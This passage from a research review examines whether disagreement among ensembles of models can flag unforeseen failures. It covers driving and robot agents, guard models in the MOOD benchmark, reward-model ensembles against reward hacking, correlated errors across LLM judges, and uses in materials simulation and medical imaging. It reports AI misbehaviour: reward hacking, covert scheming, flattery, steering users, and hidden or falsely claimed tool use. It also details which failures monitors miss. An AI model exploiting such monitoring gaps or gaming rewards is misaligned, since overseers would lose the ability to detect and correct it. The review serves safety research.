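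CARNOVEL measures detection by the correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and the car's infractions. This correlation could be high even if the uncertainty rose only as the car left the road, so it does not by itself show that a driver would have had time to respond. But the design allows an early warning, since the ensemble members score a path before the car follows it.

The scenes were physically unfamiliar, but the standard for good driving was the same as in training. Filos and colleagues note that driving models can learn misleading features, which then cause errors in new scenes. If every ensemble member had learned the same misleading feature, they would all score the same dangerous path highly, and the car would take it without asking for help.

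### Recent tests of robots and other agents

Recent work on unfamiliar situations often monitors one policy instead of an ensemble. In robotics, for example, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses the internal features of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, to estimate how far the robot has got with its task. A robot in an unfamiliar state can no longer advance the task, so its estimated progress should stall. The estimate did stall when the experimenters blurred the images a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a task.

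They trained detectors on familiar and unfamiliar data from three tasks and tested them on three others, for all 20 ways of dividing the six tasks. The progress detector had the best score on the tasks it was trained on, 0.910. On new tasks it scored 0.851, while the best competing method scored 0.917. These are strong results for disturbances that stop the robot from working. But an agent with the wrong goal may make good progress towards it. In CoinRun, a progress estimate learned in training would probably keep rising as the agent passed the coin and stall only at the wall, which is also where the uncertainty triggers made the agent ask for help.

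*OOD-RL-Bench* covers a wider range of disturbances, testing eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The detectors easily found corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime. A detector that measures how common a state was in training did best on stuck actuators, while another, PEDM, did best when the environment began to respond differently to the agent's actions. The strong results on changed dynamics came with a longer delay before the alarm, which can make the alarm useless in a landing. The benchmark's anomalies affect what the spacecraft observes and how it moves, but none of them separates two goals that coincided in training.

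Language-model agents have a related difficulty with incomplete instructions. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that coding agents built on frontier models scored 75–89% when they had all the information they needed, but 4–24% when they had to detect for themselves that something was missing or ambiguous. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the agents could do the work but were poor at judging when to ask, and that reinforcement learning can close this gap. That training requires examples of ambiguous tasks, so its success would not show that an agent also asks about kinds of ambiguity nobody had thought of.

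When no expert is available, an agent can stop instead of asking. Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) on 12 language models and 144 tasks involving tools. Adding an instruction to quit if, for example, the agent could not rule out harmful consequences raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. Mentioning that the agent could quit, without telling it when to, raised safety by 0.17. Plaut cautions that the experiment cannot separate the effect of quitting from that of a prompt that makes the agent think about safety. The result is still a useful baseline for an ensemble, which costs several times as much to run as one agent with a longer prompt.

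### Scene, goal and timing

The studies with ensembles differ both in what changed and in when a warning could arrive:

| Study | What differed from training | Did two possible goals come apart? | When the warning came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menda and colleagues | States reached through the novice's own errors | No | Before each action, with an expert present |
| Kenton and colleagues | New levels from the same generator | No | Most useful one step before a fall, often after take-off |
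| Filos and colleagues | Unfamiliar driving scenes | No | Before the car follows the path, by design |
| Czempin and colleagues | Coin in a new place | Yes | No better timed than random requests, judging by returns |

Ensembles gave useful signals in the three studies where the scene or the agent's position was unfamiliar but the goal was as clear as before. They did no better than chance in the one study where two goals no longer led to the same behavior. This fits the explanation that ordinary training gives the members different guesses about unfamiliar scenes but the same wrong goal. However, the four studies used different agents, tasks and measures, and none exposed the same ensemble to both kinds of shift. One failed test with an undescribed ensemble is also weak evidence for a general rule.

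How late a warning can come and still be useful depends on the task. In the jump over lava, the last useful moment is just before take-off. With a displaced coin there may be no such moment, because the agent can turn round, which is why late requests could still help in Czempin and colleagues' experiments. Plaut's coffee robot has to ask before it touches the vase. The warning must also leave time for the person to respond. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres while a driver takes two seconds to respond, so the alarm has to come at least 40 metres before the hazard unless the car can safely slow down by itself.

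An ensemble can't raise an alarm until its members' outputs diverge, and when they diverge depends on which outputs the monitor compares. If one member has learned "get the coin" and another has learned "go right", their next actions may agree until the agent is beside the coin. A monitor that compares their plans can detect the conflict as soon as the coin comes into view, because one plan ends at the coin and the other continues to the wall. Filos and colleagues compared plans this way, but on roads where the members had no reason to hold different goals.

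Early warning is also difficult because every step is another chance for a false alarm. If steps were independent, an alarm that fires on 1% of ordinary steps would interrupt 63% of ordinary 100-step runs. To interrupt only 1% of those runs, developers would have to set the threshold so that the alarm fires on about one ordinary step in 10,000. In practice, neighbouring steps resemble each other and false alarms cluster, so the threshold could be less strict. But a threshold nearly that strict would still miss much of the mild disagreement that precedes an error and fire only on strong disagreement, which may come too late.

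## Experiments on language-model monitors, reward models and models from different developers

Companies that deploy language models often run a second model, called a guard model, which reads each conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. Developers train guard models on failures they already know about, so a new kind of failure is an unforeseen distribution shift. Disagreement within an ensemble of guard models might reveal such a failure. But ensemble members often share the same pretraining, the initial stage of training on huge collections of text.

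### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that tests monitors on failures absent from their training data. Such test cases are hard to find for existing guard models because developers train those models on vast safety datasets. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that left out several known kinds of failure.

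Seven test sets contain the failures they left out. Four have unusual prompts and cover jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past safety training), false claims about the use of software tools, tool use that the assistant hides from the user, and code with security flaws. The other three have ordinary prompts but unusual answers, in which the assistant covertly pursues a harmful goal (which the benchmark calls scheming), flatters the user to an extreme degree, or steers the user towards harmful choices. Each set holds between 583 and 2,203 conversations.

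Feng and colleagues used another language model to check that these failures were rare in the guard models' training data. It flagged fewer than 3% of a sample of training conversations for six of the seven kinds of failure, and 7.8% for answers that steer the user. They attribute most of these flags to mistakes by the checking model.

To compare monitors fairly, they set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 ordinary safe conversations, without using any held-out failures. They then measured each monitor's recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flagged.

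### Five guard models from one base

The ensemble had five members. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned all of them from the same pretrained model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The ensemble's score for a conversation x was the highest score from any member:

S(x) = max( S₁(x), …, S₅(x) ).

A single member that rates a conversation unsafe can therefore trigger a warning. The score is also high when all five members agree that a conversation is unsafe, so it combines disagreement with the ordinary judgement of a guard model. One ensemble is built from Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and the other from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the recall of each ensemble and of a single guard model with the same base.

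| Test set | Gemma, one model | Gemma, ensemble | Qwen, one model | Qwen, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 26.5% | 24.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 19.1% | 20.7% |
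| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% | 52.4% |
| Steering the user | 82.7% | 80.4% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 32.0% | 33.5% |
| Average of the seven held-out sets | 31.3% | 29.5% | 24.0% | 25.8% |

The reported averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which makes them seven or eight points higher than the averages for unforeseen failures alone. On Gemma, the ensemble did slightly worse than a single model by either average, and on Qwen it did slightly better. The ensemble used five times the computation but performed almost the same. Results for Gemma were similar at other false alarm rates, with the ensemble 0.3 points ahead at 0.5% and 1.6 points behind at 2%.

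Feng and colleagues explain that the members' outputs were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single guard model. Taking the highest of five scores can even reduce recall, because it also raises the scores of some safe conversations, and the threshold then has to rise to keep the false alarm rate at 1%. A score based on the spread between members might have behaved differently, but there is little spread to measure when members give nearly the same outputs.

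### Perplexity and distance from familiar conversations

Two other detectors did better by measuring how unusual a conversation was. The first uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each actual next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict safe conversations and used its average perplexity per token as the warning score.

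The second detector uses the guard model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a conversation. Let z be the activations for a new conversation, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the activations for safe training conversations. The Mahalanobis distance is

d = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

The distance measures how far a conversation is from the mean, relative to the usual variation. Suppose one feature normally varies by about 1 unit and another, unrelated feature by about 10. A conversation that differs from the mean by 5 units gets a distance of 5 if the difference is in the first feature, but only 0.5 if it is in the second.

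Feng and colleagues added each detector's score to the guard model's score, multiplied by a weight λ. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, again without using any held-out failures. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
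| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Steering the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's summary reports a rise from 39% to 45% from using both detectors. An appendix gives 44.8% instead of 45.7% for the same combination. On the seven held-out sets alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

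Perplexity worked well on extreme flattery because surprising words occur throughout the answer. A false claim about a tool may involve only a few unusual tokens, which barely change the average surprise per token. Suppose ordinary tokens carry 2 bits of surprise and unusual ones carry 10. If half the tokens in a 200-token conversation are unusual, the average is 6 bits, but if only five are, it is 2.2 bits.

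The Mahalanobis detector compares whole patterns of activations, so a few important tokens can affect it more. In a plot of one guard model's activations, ordinary conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Conversations with insecure code or deceptive tool use lay far from that line, and the detector produced its largest relative gains in recall on these sets. Conversations with extreme flattery or steering lay along the line, where the guard model was already effective and the detector helped less.

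Even so, no method that Feng and colleagues tried reached 20% recall on insecure code or either kind of tool deception. They note that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in training. The results also depended on which activations were used. The guard model's activations at the last token gave the 44.8% average, while the five alternatives gave between 39.3% and 40.6%. A developer facing an unforeseen failure would have no examples of it to guide that choice.

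For the Qwen models, adding detection methods helped about as much as a large increase in size. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of a guard model with 32 billion parameters and no detector. This pattern was weaker for Gemma, where using both detectors gave almost no benefit in the largest model. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

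### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Unusual conversations can be safe, so MOOD includes 500 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili, and measures how many each monitor flags at the usual threshold.

| Monitor | Average recall | False alarms on Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
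| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

A false alarm rate of 1% on familiar conversations therefore did not rule out a rate of 98% on harmless new ones. The ensemble had the advantage of raising no false alarms here, but its recall shows that it also missed most of the unforeseen failures.

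Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to calculate the distance cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Developers can make this fix only after someone has reviewed the flagged conversations and found them safe. Until then, reviewers would have to check nearly every conversation in the new language.

Another method caused far fewer false alarms. Feng and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned model, one trained to follow written requests, how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. Adding its stated uncertainty to the Gemma guard model's score raised average recall to 41.2%, with false alarms on 1.1% of Swahili conversations. But across the six base models they tested, the effect ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of about three.

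### Broader training, and what pretraining already contains

Developers could also train guard models on more kinds of failure and hope that they generalize to new ones. Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on six of the held-out failures and tested it on the seventh. When the seventh was scheming, the model caught 81.6% of conversations. They also trained six guard models with one additional failure each and counted a scheming conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. These caught 58.4%, so training one model on all six failures together helped. Combined training did worse on jailbreaks, catching 61.2% against 68.6%, and it still caught only 1.9% of insecure code.

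Training the members of an ensemble on different failures may be a better way to build one. The six separate guard models were trained this way, and together they caught 68.6% of jailbreaks and 58.4% of scheming, compared with 46.3% and 37.1% for the original guard model. But each had its own 1% false alarm rate, so together they might have flagged up to 6% of ordinary safe conversations. Doubling the original model's false alarm rate to 2% raised its average recall from 38.8% to 44.1%. Without a test at equal false alarm rates, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on different failures.

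A more basic limitation of MOOD is that Feng and colleagues controlled the data used to fine-tune their guard models, but not the data used to pretrain the base models. They acknowledge that the seven failures are not new relative to the pretraining data, but argue that models learn most of their safety behaviour after pretraining. The result for insecure code supports this argument, because the guard model flagged none of the flawed code even though text from the internet contains many discussions of security flaws.

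Pretraining may still have helped with other failures. A model that has read about manipulation might recognize an answer that steers the user, even if its safety training contained no such answer. In that case, the recall of 82.7% would overstate how well the monitor could handle failures that were also absent from pretraining. All five ensemble members inherit the same knowledge and gaps, so comparing them cannot show whether pretraining helped. A stricter test would be to remove one kind of failure from the pretraining data and train several base models from scratch.

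### Reward models and the value of separate pretraining

A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how highly they would rate a new answer. Developers then train a language model to score well, and it may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking or overoptimization. This training itself causes the distribution shift, because the language model starts to write answers unlike those in the reward model's data. When the reward models in an ensemble disagree about an answer, developers can have the system lower its score instead of alerting a person.

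The first study of this idea for language models was very encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five reward models from one pretrained model on the same data. The members differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in the order of their training data. One way of combining them was

R = mean(R₁, …, R₅) − λ × variance(R₁, …, R₅),

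and another was to use the lowest of the five scores.

Suppose the members score an answer 8, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The mean is 3 and the variance is 6.4, so with λ at 0.5 the combined score is 3 − 0.5 × 6.4 = −0.2. An answer that all five score 3 gets a combined score of 3, so the language model gains nothing by exploiting the one member that gave an 8. But if all five wrongly give an answer 8, the combined score is also 8.

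Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model, rather than people, as the source of correct ratings. In one test, they had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. When a single reward model gave the scores, choosing from more answers eventually made the chosen answers worse by the larger model's ratings. Both cautious methods prevented this decline. When the researchers instead trained the language model on the scores, both methods reduced the decline, and they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

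Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random starting values and different samples of the same text collection for the five. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task, with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary data.

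These models let them compare two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. In a "finetune" ensemble, the members came from one pretraining run, and in a "pretrain" ensemble they came from five. For summaries selected by the largest reward models, a still larger model preferred the result to the original language model's summary in the following share of cases:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
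|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90% |

When answers were selected because one reward model scored them highest, other models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate them, while models from different runs gave them much lower scores. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that finetune ensembles are not diverse enough because their members share a pretrained state. A plausible reason is that all five members lack whatever features their shared pretraining did not provide.

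Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared errors. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data were lists. After a language model was trained against the ensemble, roughly 50% of its answers were lists. In a summarization task, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training doubled the length of the model's summaries. In another task that rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong. Training against a single member of the ensemble caused the same kinds of change, so disagreement among the members gave no protection.

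Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way, much as networks can all extend the same straight line beyond their data. The ensemble members were pretrained separately but learned from the same human preferences, and any of them could learn a slight preference for length. In the factual accuracy task, the pretrain ensemble had hardly any advantage over the finetune ensemble, perhaps because giving short answers was such an easy strategy.

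The way researchers judge success may also hide shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they replaced their usual judge with a model that had not been trained on the same preference data. Coste and colleagues used the same larger reward model to supply their ensemble's training preferences and to judge the results, so their test could not reveal that model's own errors.

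*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later proposed that members share even more, with one shared network and a separate linear layer for each member, much like the heads in DivDis. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also finds that disagreement does not reveal errors that all judges share. It cites a study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples for labelling by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

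The guard models in MOOD share their pretraining, like the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' finetune ensembles. The poor results in MOOD therefore don't rule out that disagreement between separately pretrained guard models would be more useful.

### Models from different developers

Pretraining five large models is too expensive for most developers, but they can buy access to models from several companies. Different teams built these models, using different architectures and training data, so one might expect the models to make different mistakes.

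Engineers had the same hope for independently written software. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether the programs failed independently, as majority voting among several versions assumes. After a million tests of each program, they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, in a conclusion quoted by the engineering writer Jack Ganssle. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the programs were individually very reliable but failed together far more often than expected by chance. Later research, reviewed in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), identified gaps and ambiguities in the specification as an important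 cause of shared failures. Underspecified training data could affect separately trained models in a similar way.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
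|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, sharing a company raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed an estimated 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On HuggingFace, sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6, while the same difference in accuracy added about 5. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

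Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that also uses the models' probabilities. It is called CAPA and has the form

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the average chance, over the questions, that the two models give the same answer if each draws one from its own probabilities. c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of equal accuracy. Suppose each model gives the correct answer an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. Independent models would agree about 65% of the time, so an observed agreement of 75% gives a κ of about 0.28. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than accuracy alone explains, and the maximum is 1.

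By this measure, language models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the judged models' accuracy. A language model that monitors a similar one may therefore approve mistakes it would have made itself.

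The pattern persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and calculated the correlation between their errors. They convert an average correlation ρ among n judges into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provide as much statistical information as about 1.4 independent judges. On the same pairs, ten judges made from five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.18 and were equivalent to about 3.75 independent judges. Changing only the training seed again added little variety, as a second judge trained with a different seed raised the effective number of judges by just 0.11.

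In several other tests, models from different companies or families did not reliably make more independent errors. In Hossain and colleagues' data, pairs of frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found that they erred on the same questions in the same direction. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated within a model family than between families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the judge than one from the judge's own family. Pairing a model that was reluctant to decide with a decisive one helped most, though this comparison covered only six set-ups.

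*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives likely reasons for this similarity. Companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models, and evaluate their products on the same benchmarks. It also reports that combining different models in software made their failures less correlated. However, reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent, and the gain depended strongly on which models the developers combined.

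Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models don't share a misconception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so part of such a correlation comes from the events rather than the models.

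### From correlated errors to missed alarms

These studies measured errors on benchmark questions, not after an unforeseen shift, and none set an alarm threshold. The models' pretraining data may also have included some of the questions or close variants of them. The studies' figures still allow rough estimates of how an alarm might perform.

Suppose two frontier judges are each wrong on 8% of cases, close to the error rate Hossain and colleagues found, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Both are then wrong on about 4.8% of cases. Since there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are wrong. Disagreement between them would flag about 40% of the first judge's errors and falsely flag about 3.5% of the cases it gets right.

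Frontier models had a much lower error correlation with the smaller open-weight judges, at 0.07. A smaller judge with an error rate of 34%, the average in that test, would disagree with the frontier judge on about 55% of the cases the frontier judge gets wrong, but also on about a third of the cases it gets right. Most of the alarms would therefore be false, caused by the smaller judge's own mistakes, even though the low correlation makes it look like a good monitor.

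Adding models can expose more errors even when a majority vote does not improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. An alarm that fired whenever any model dissented would have caught about 90% of the vote's errors. It would also have fired whenever a single weak model got a question wrong, and the study does not report how many of those questions the vote answered correctly.

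## Records from systems in use, and what the alarms cost

Researchers who simulate materials have routinely used ensemble disagreement for years. Their simulations move atoms step by step according to the forces between them. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces, but it needs so much computation that a simulation is usually limited to hundreds of atoms and about 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A neural network trained on DFT results, called a neural potential, is much faster, but its predictions can be badly wrong for arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data.

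### Labelling loops in atomistic simulation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Active Learning of Uniformly Accurate Inter-atomic Potentials for Materials Simulation*, introduced DP-GEN, a procedure that uses disagreement to decide which arrangements need a DFT calculation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DP-GEN*, turned it into open-source software and described a complete run for copper. Each round has five steps:

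1. Train four networks on the same DFT data, with different random starting values.
2. Simulate copper with the neural potential at a range of temperatures and pressures, and record the atoms' positions every 0.02 picoseconds.
3. For each recorded arrangement, calculate how much the four predicted forces on each atom differ, and keep the largest value, ε.
4. Accept the prediction if ε is below 0.05 eV/Å (a unit of force). Treat the arrangement as a candidate for labelling if ε is between 0.05 and 0.20. Discard it if ε is 0.20 or more, because the atoms have probably reached a physically impossible arrangement.
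5. Pick candidates at random, up to 300 for each bulk crystal structure, calculate their forces with DFT and add the results to the training data.

The disagreement score is

ε = maxᵢ √⟨‖Fᵢ − F̄ᵢ‖²⟩,

where Fᵢ is one member's predicted force on atom i, F̄ᵢ is the members' average, and the angle brackets mean an average over the members. The maximum matters because a failure may involve a single atom. Suppose the members differ by 0.07 eV/Å on one atom and by 0.01 on the other 99. The maximum is 0.07, which makes the arrangement a candidate, but the average over all atoms is only about 0.011.

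The copper run took 48 rounds. The simulations produced 25 million arrangements, and the developers labelled 7,646 of them, or 0.03%, with DFT. In the earlier study of aluminium, magnesium and their alloys, the share was 0.0044%, or roughly 29,000 of about 650 million. The finished copper potential agreed well with DFT on three crystal structures that the developers had not explicitly included in the training data, such as the diamond structure. The loop can therefore produce a good potential from very few labels, but these results do not establish that the potential was accurate on every arrangement left unlabelled.

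DP-GEN's upper threshold discards the atomic arrangements on which ensemble members disagree most, whereas a system meant to warn of surprises would flag them. Discarding them is sensible early in training, when a poor potential can push atoms almost on top of one another. After deployment, however, an extreme score might come from a real event that nobody had foreseen.

The loop also depends on which arrangements of atoms the simulations reach. *Deep Potentials for Materials Science* (2022) describes DP-GEN as converged once it has explored all relevant configurations, but the developers have to decide which ones are relevant. A flawed potential can keep the atoms away from the arrangements that would expose the flaw, and the ensemble's members cannot disagree about arrangements that never occur in the simulations. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin,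 2026), a review of more than seventy studies, describes work by Kang and colleagues on 112 materials. The potentials had very small test errors, yet about 9% of the materials showed qualitatively wrong behaviour in rare events. In copper iodide, for example, the potential had failed to learn a defect that forms spontaneously.

Researchers running simulations can counter this by searching for disagreement. Kulichenko and colleagues added an artificial force that pushes atoms towards arrangements where the ensemble's members disagree. In half a nanosecond of simulated time, the force produced 90 proton transfers within an acetylacetone molecule, while an ordinary simulation at the same temperature produced none.

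### How well disagreement tracked the error

Kahle and Zipoli (2021), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, compared disagreement with true errors, which they found by calculating the correct forces separately. Most of their ensembles had eight members that differed only in their random seeds. For each material in the table, the multiplier is the factor by which disagreement had to be scaled up to cover 90% of the errors.

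| Material | Unfamiliar test data | Multiplier | Finding large errors by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | 1,500 K, after training up to 1,000 K | 14 | Hardly better than random choice |
| Liquid water | Arrangements with higher energy | 7.7 | Better than random choice |
| Benzene molecule | Arrangements with higher energy | 1.4 | Slightly better than random choice |

A constant multiplier would not change which inputs trigger a tripwire, since the threshold would shrink along with the scores. The aluminium result is more worrying because large errors were almost as common among arrangements with low disagreement as among those with high. In water, some predictions were wrong despite having no disagreement, so no multiplier could cover every error.

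The cause was visible in a simpler test with two atoms, where all eight members departed from the true curve in much the same way outside the training range. When Kahle and Zipoli gave individual units randomly chosen activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output), the members' predictions spread out more and their disagreement became a better guide to the error.

In *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) used a larger shift, training 30 networks on liquid silicon and testing them on eight crystal structures, two kinds of defect and a surface. Even on new samples of the liquid, the networks' errors had an average correlation of 0.85. Giving whole ensembles different samples of the training data did not lower this correlation.

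As the ordinary diamond form of silicon expanded or contracted, disagreement was mostly unrelated to the error. For the two defects, the formation energy was wrong by about 1 eV and disagreement was also substantial. An alarm might therefore have fired, but the ensemble's uncertainty interval never contained the true value. Lu and colleagues conclude that outside the training domain, disagreement could not be trusted to warn even of qualitatively wrong results.

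Larger ensembles did not remove the problem. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, built ensembles of 100 models for carbon in four ways: with resampled training data, dropout, new random starting values, and snapshots from a single training run. They used these ensembles to calculate how the energy of carbon crystals changes under compression and stretching, and how the crystals vibrate. On these unfamiliar tasks, disagreement often levelled off or fell while the error grew. Their networks used units whose outputs flatten at both ends, so a plausible cause is that all the members flatten together, as in the extrapolation experiments with sigmoid units.

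Other evidence favours ensembles. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) compared them with three methods that need only one network and less computation. Ensembles were consistently good at ranking uncertainty outside the training domain, and they produced the most robust potentials. They can still miss large errors, even when they are the best available method. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) suggests a remedy for one source of shared error, a model whose form cannot represent the true forces exactly. Its ensembles, built to reflect that limitation, closely matched the distribution of test errors and identified individual points with unusually large errors.

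Chepkasov and colleagues conclude that disagreement correlates only weakly and unreliably with true error in several recent comparisons. They also cite a case where randomly chosen training data worked better than actively chosen data. They still report that active learning has often cut the number of DFT calculations for a particular material about tenfold. An imperfect signal can save a lot of work in a labelling loop because the loop only has to find enough useful examples to improve the model, whereas a safety monitor has to find the particular input that will cause harm.

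### Why simulation is a favourable case

A simulation that uses a neural potential can get a label from DFT at any hour, for any arrangement of atoms, without involving a person. DFT takes far more computing time than a network's prediction, but it is cheap compared with most expert judgements, and the same settings always define the same answer. The simulation can also pause until the label is ready. If it goes wrong in the meantime, the researchers lose computing time and can start again.

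DFT is itself an approximation, so the label may differ from how a real material would behave. Chepkasov and colleagues note that more DFT data cannot correct such errors, though experimental measurements sometimes can. The loop therefore brings the networks' predictions closer to DFT, but not necessarily closer to the real material's behavior.

Few deployed systems have all these advantages. A hospital, for example, cannot generate patients its models disagree about, and it may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

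### Checking a commercial detector of brain haemorrhages

The Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) checks a medical AI product case by case. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested it on a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The detector's design and training data are secret, so EMM compares only answers.

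Five networks with different architectures each label the CT scan given to the detector as "haemorrhage" or "no haemorrhage". The agreement level is the share of the five whose label matches the detector's. All five were trained on the same public collection of 18,370 scans, starting from weights pretrained on the same photographs.

| Detector's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
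|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 100% agreement | 60% or 80% | 0%, 20% or 40% |
| No haemorrhage | 100% agreement | 20% to 80% | 0% |

If the monitor reports "increased confidence", the radiologist can rely more on the detector. "Similar confidence" means trusting the detector about as much as without the monitor, and after "decreased confidence" the radiologist can set its answer aside and review the scan in the usual way. The thresholds depend on whether the detector finds a haemorrhage. If it finds none and four of the five networks disagree, the scan still counts as "similar confidence".

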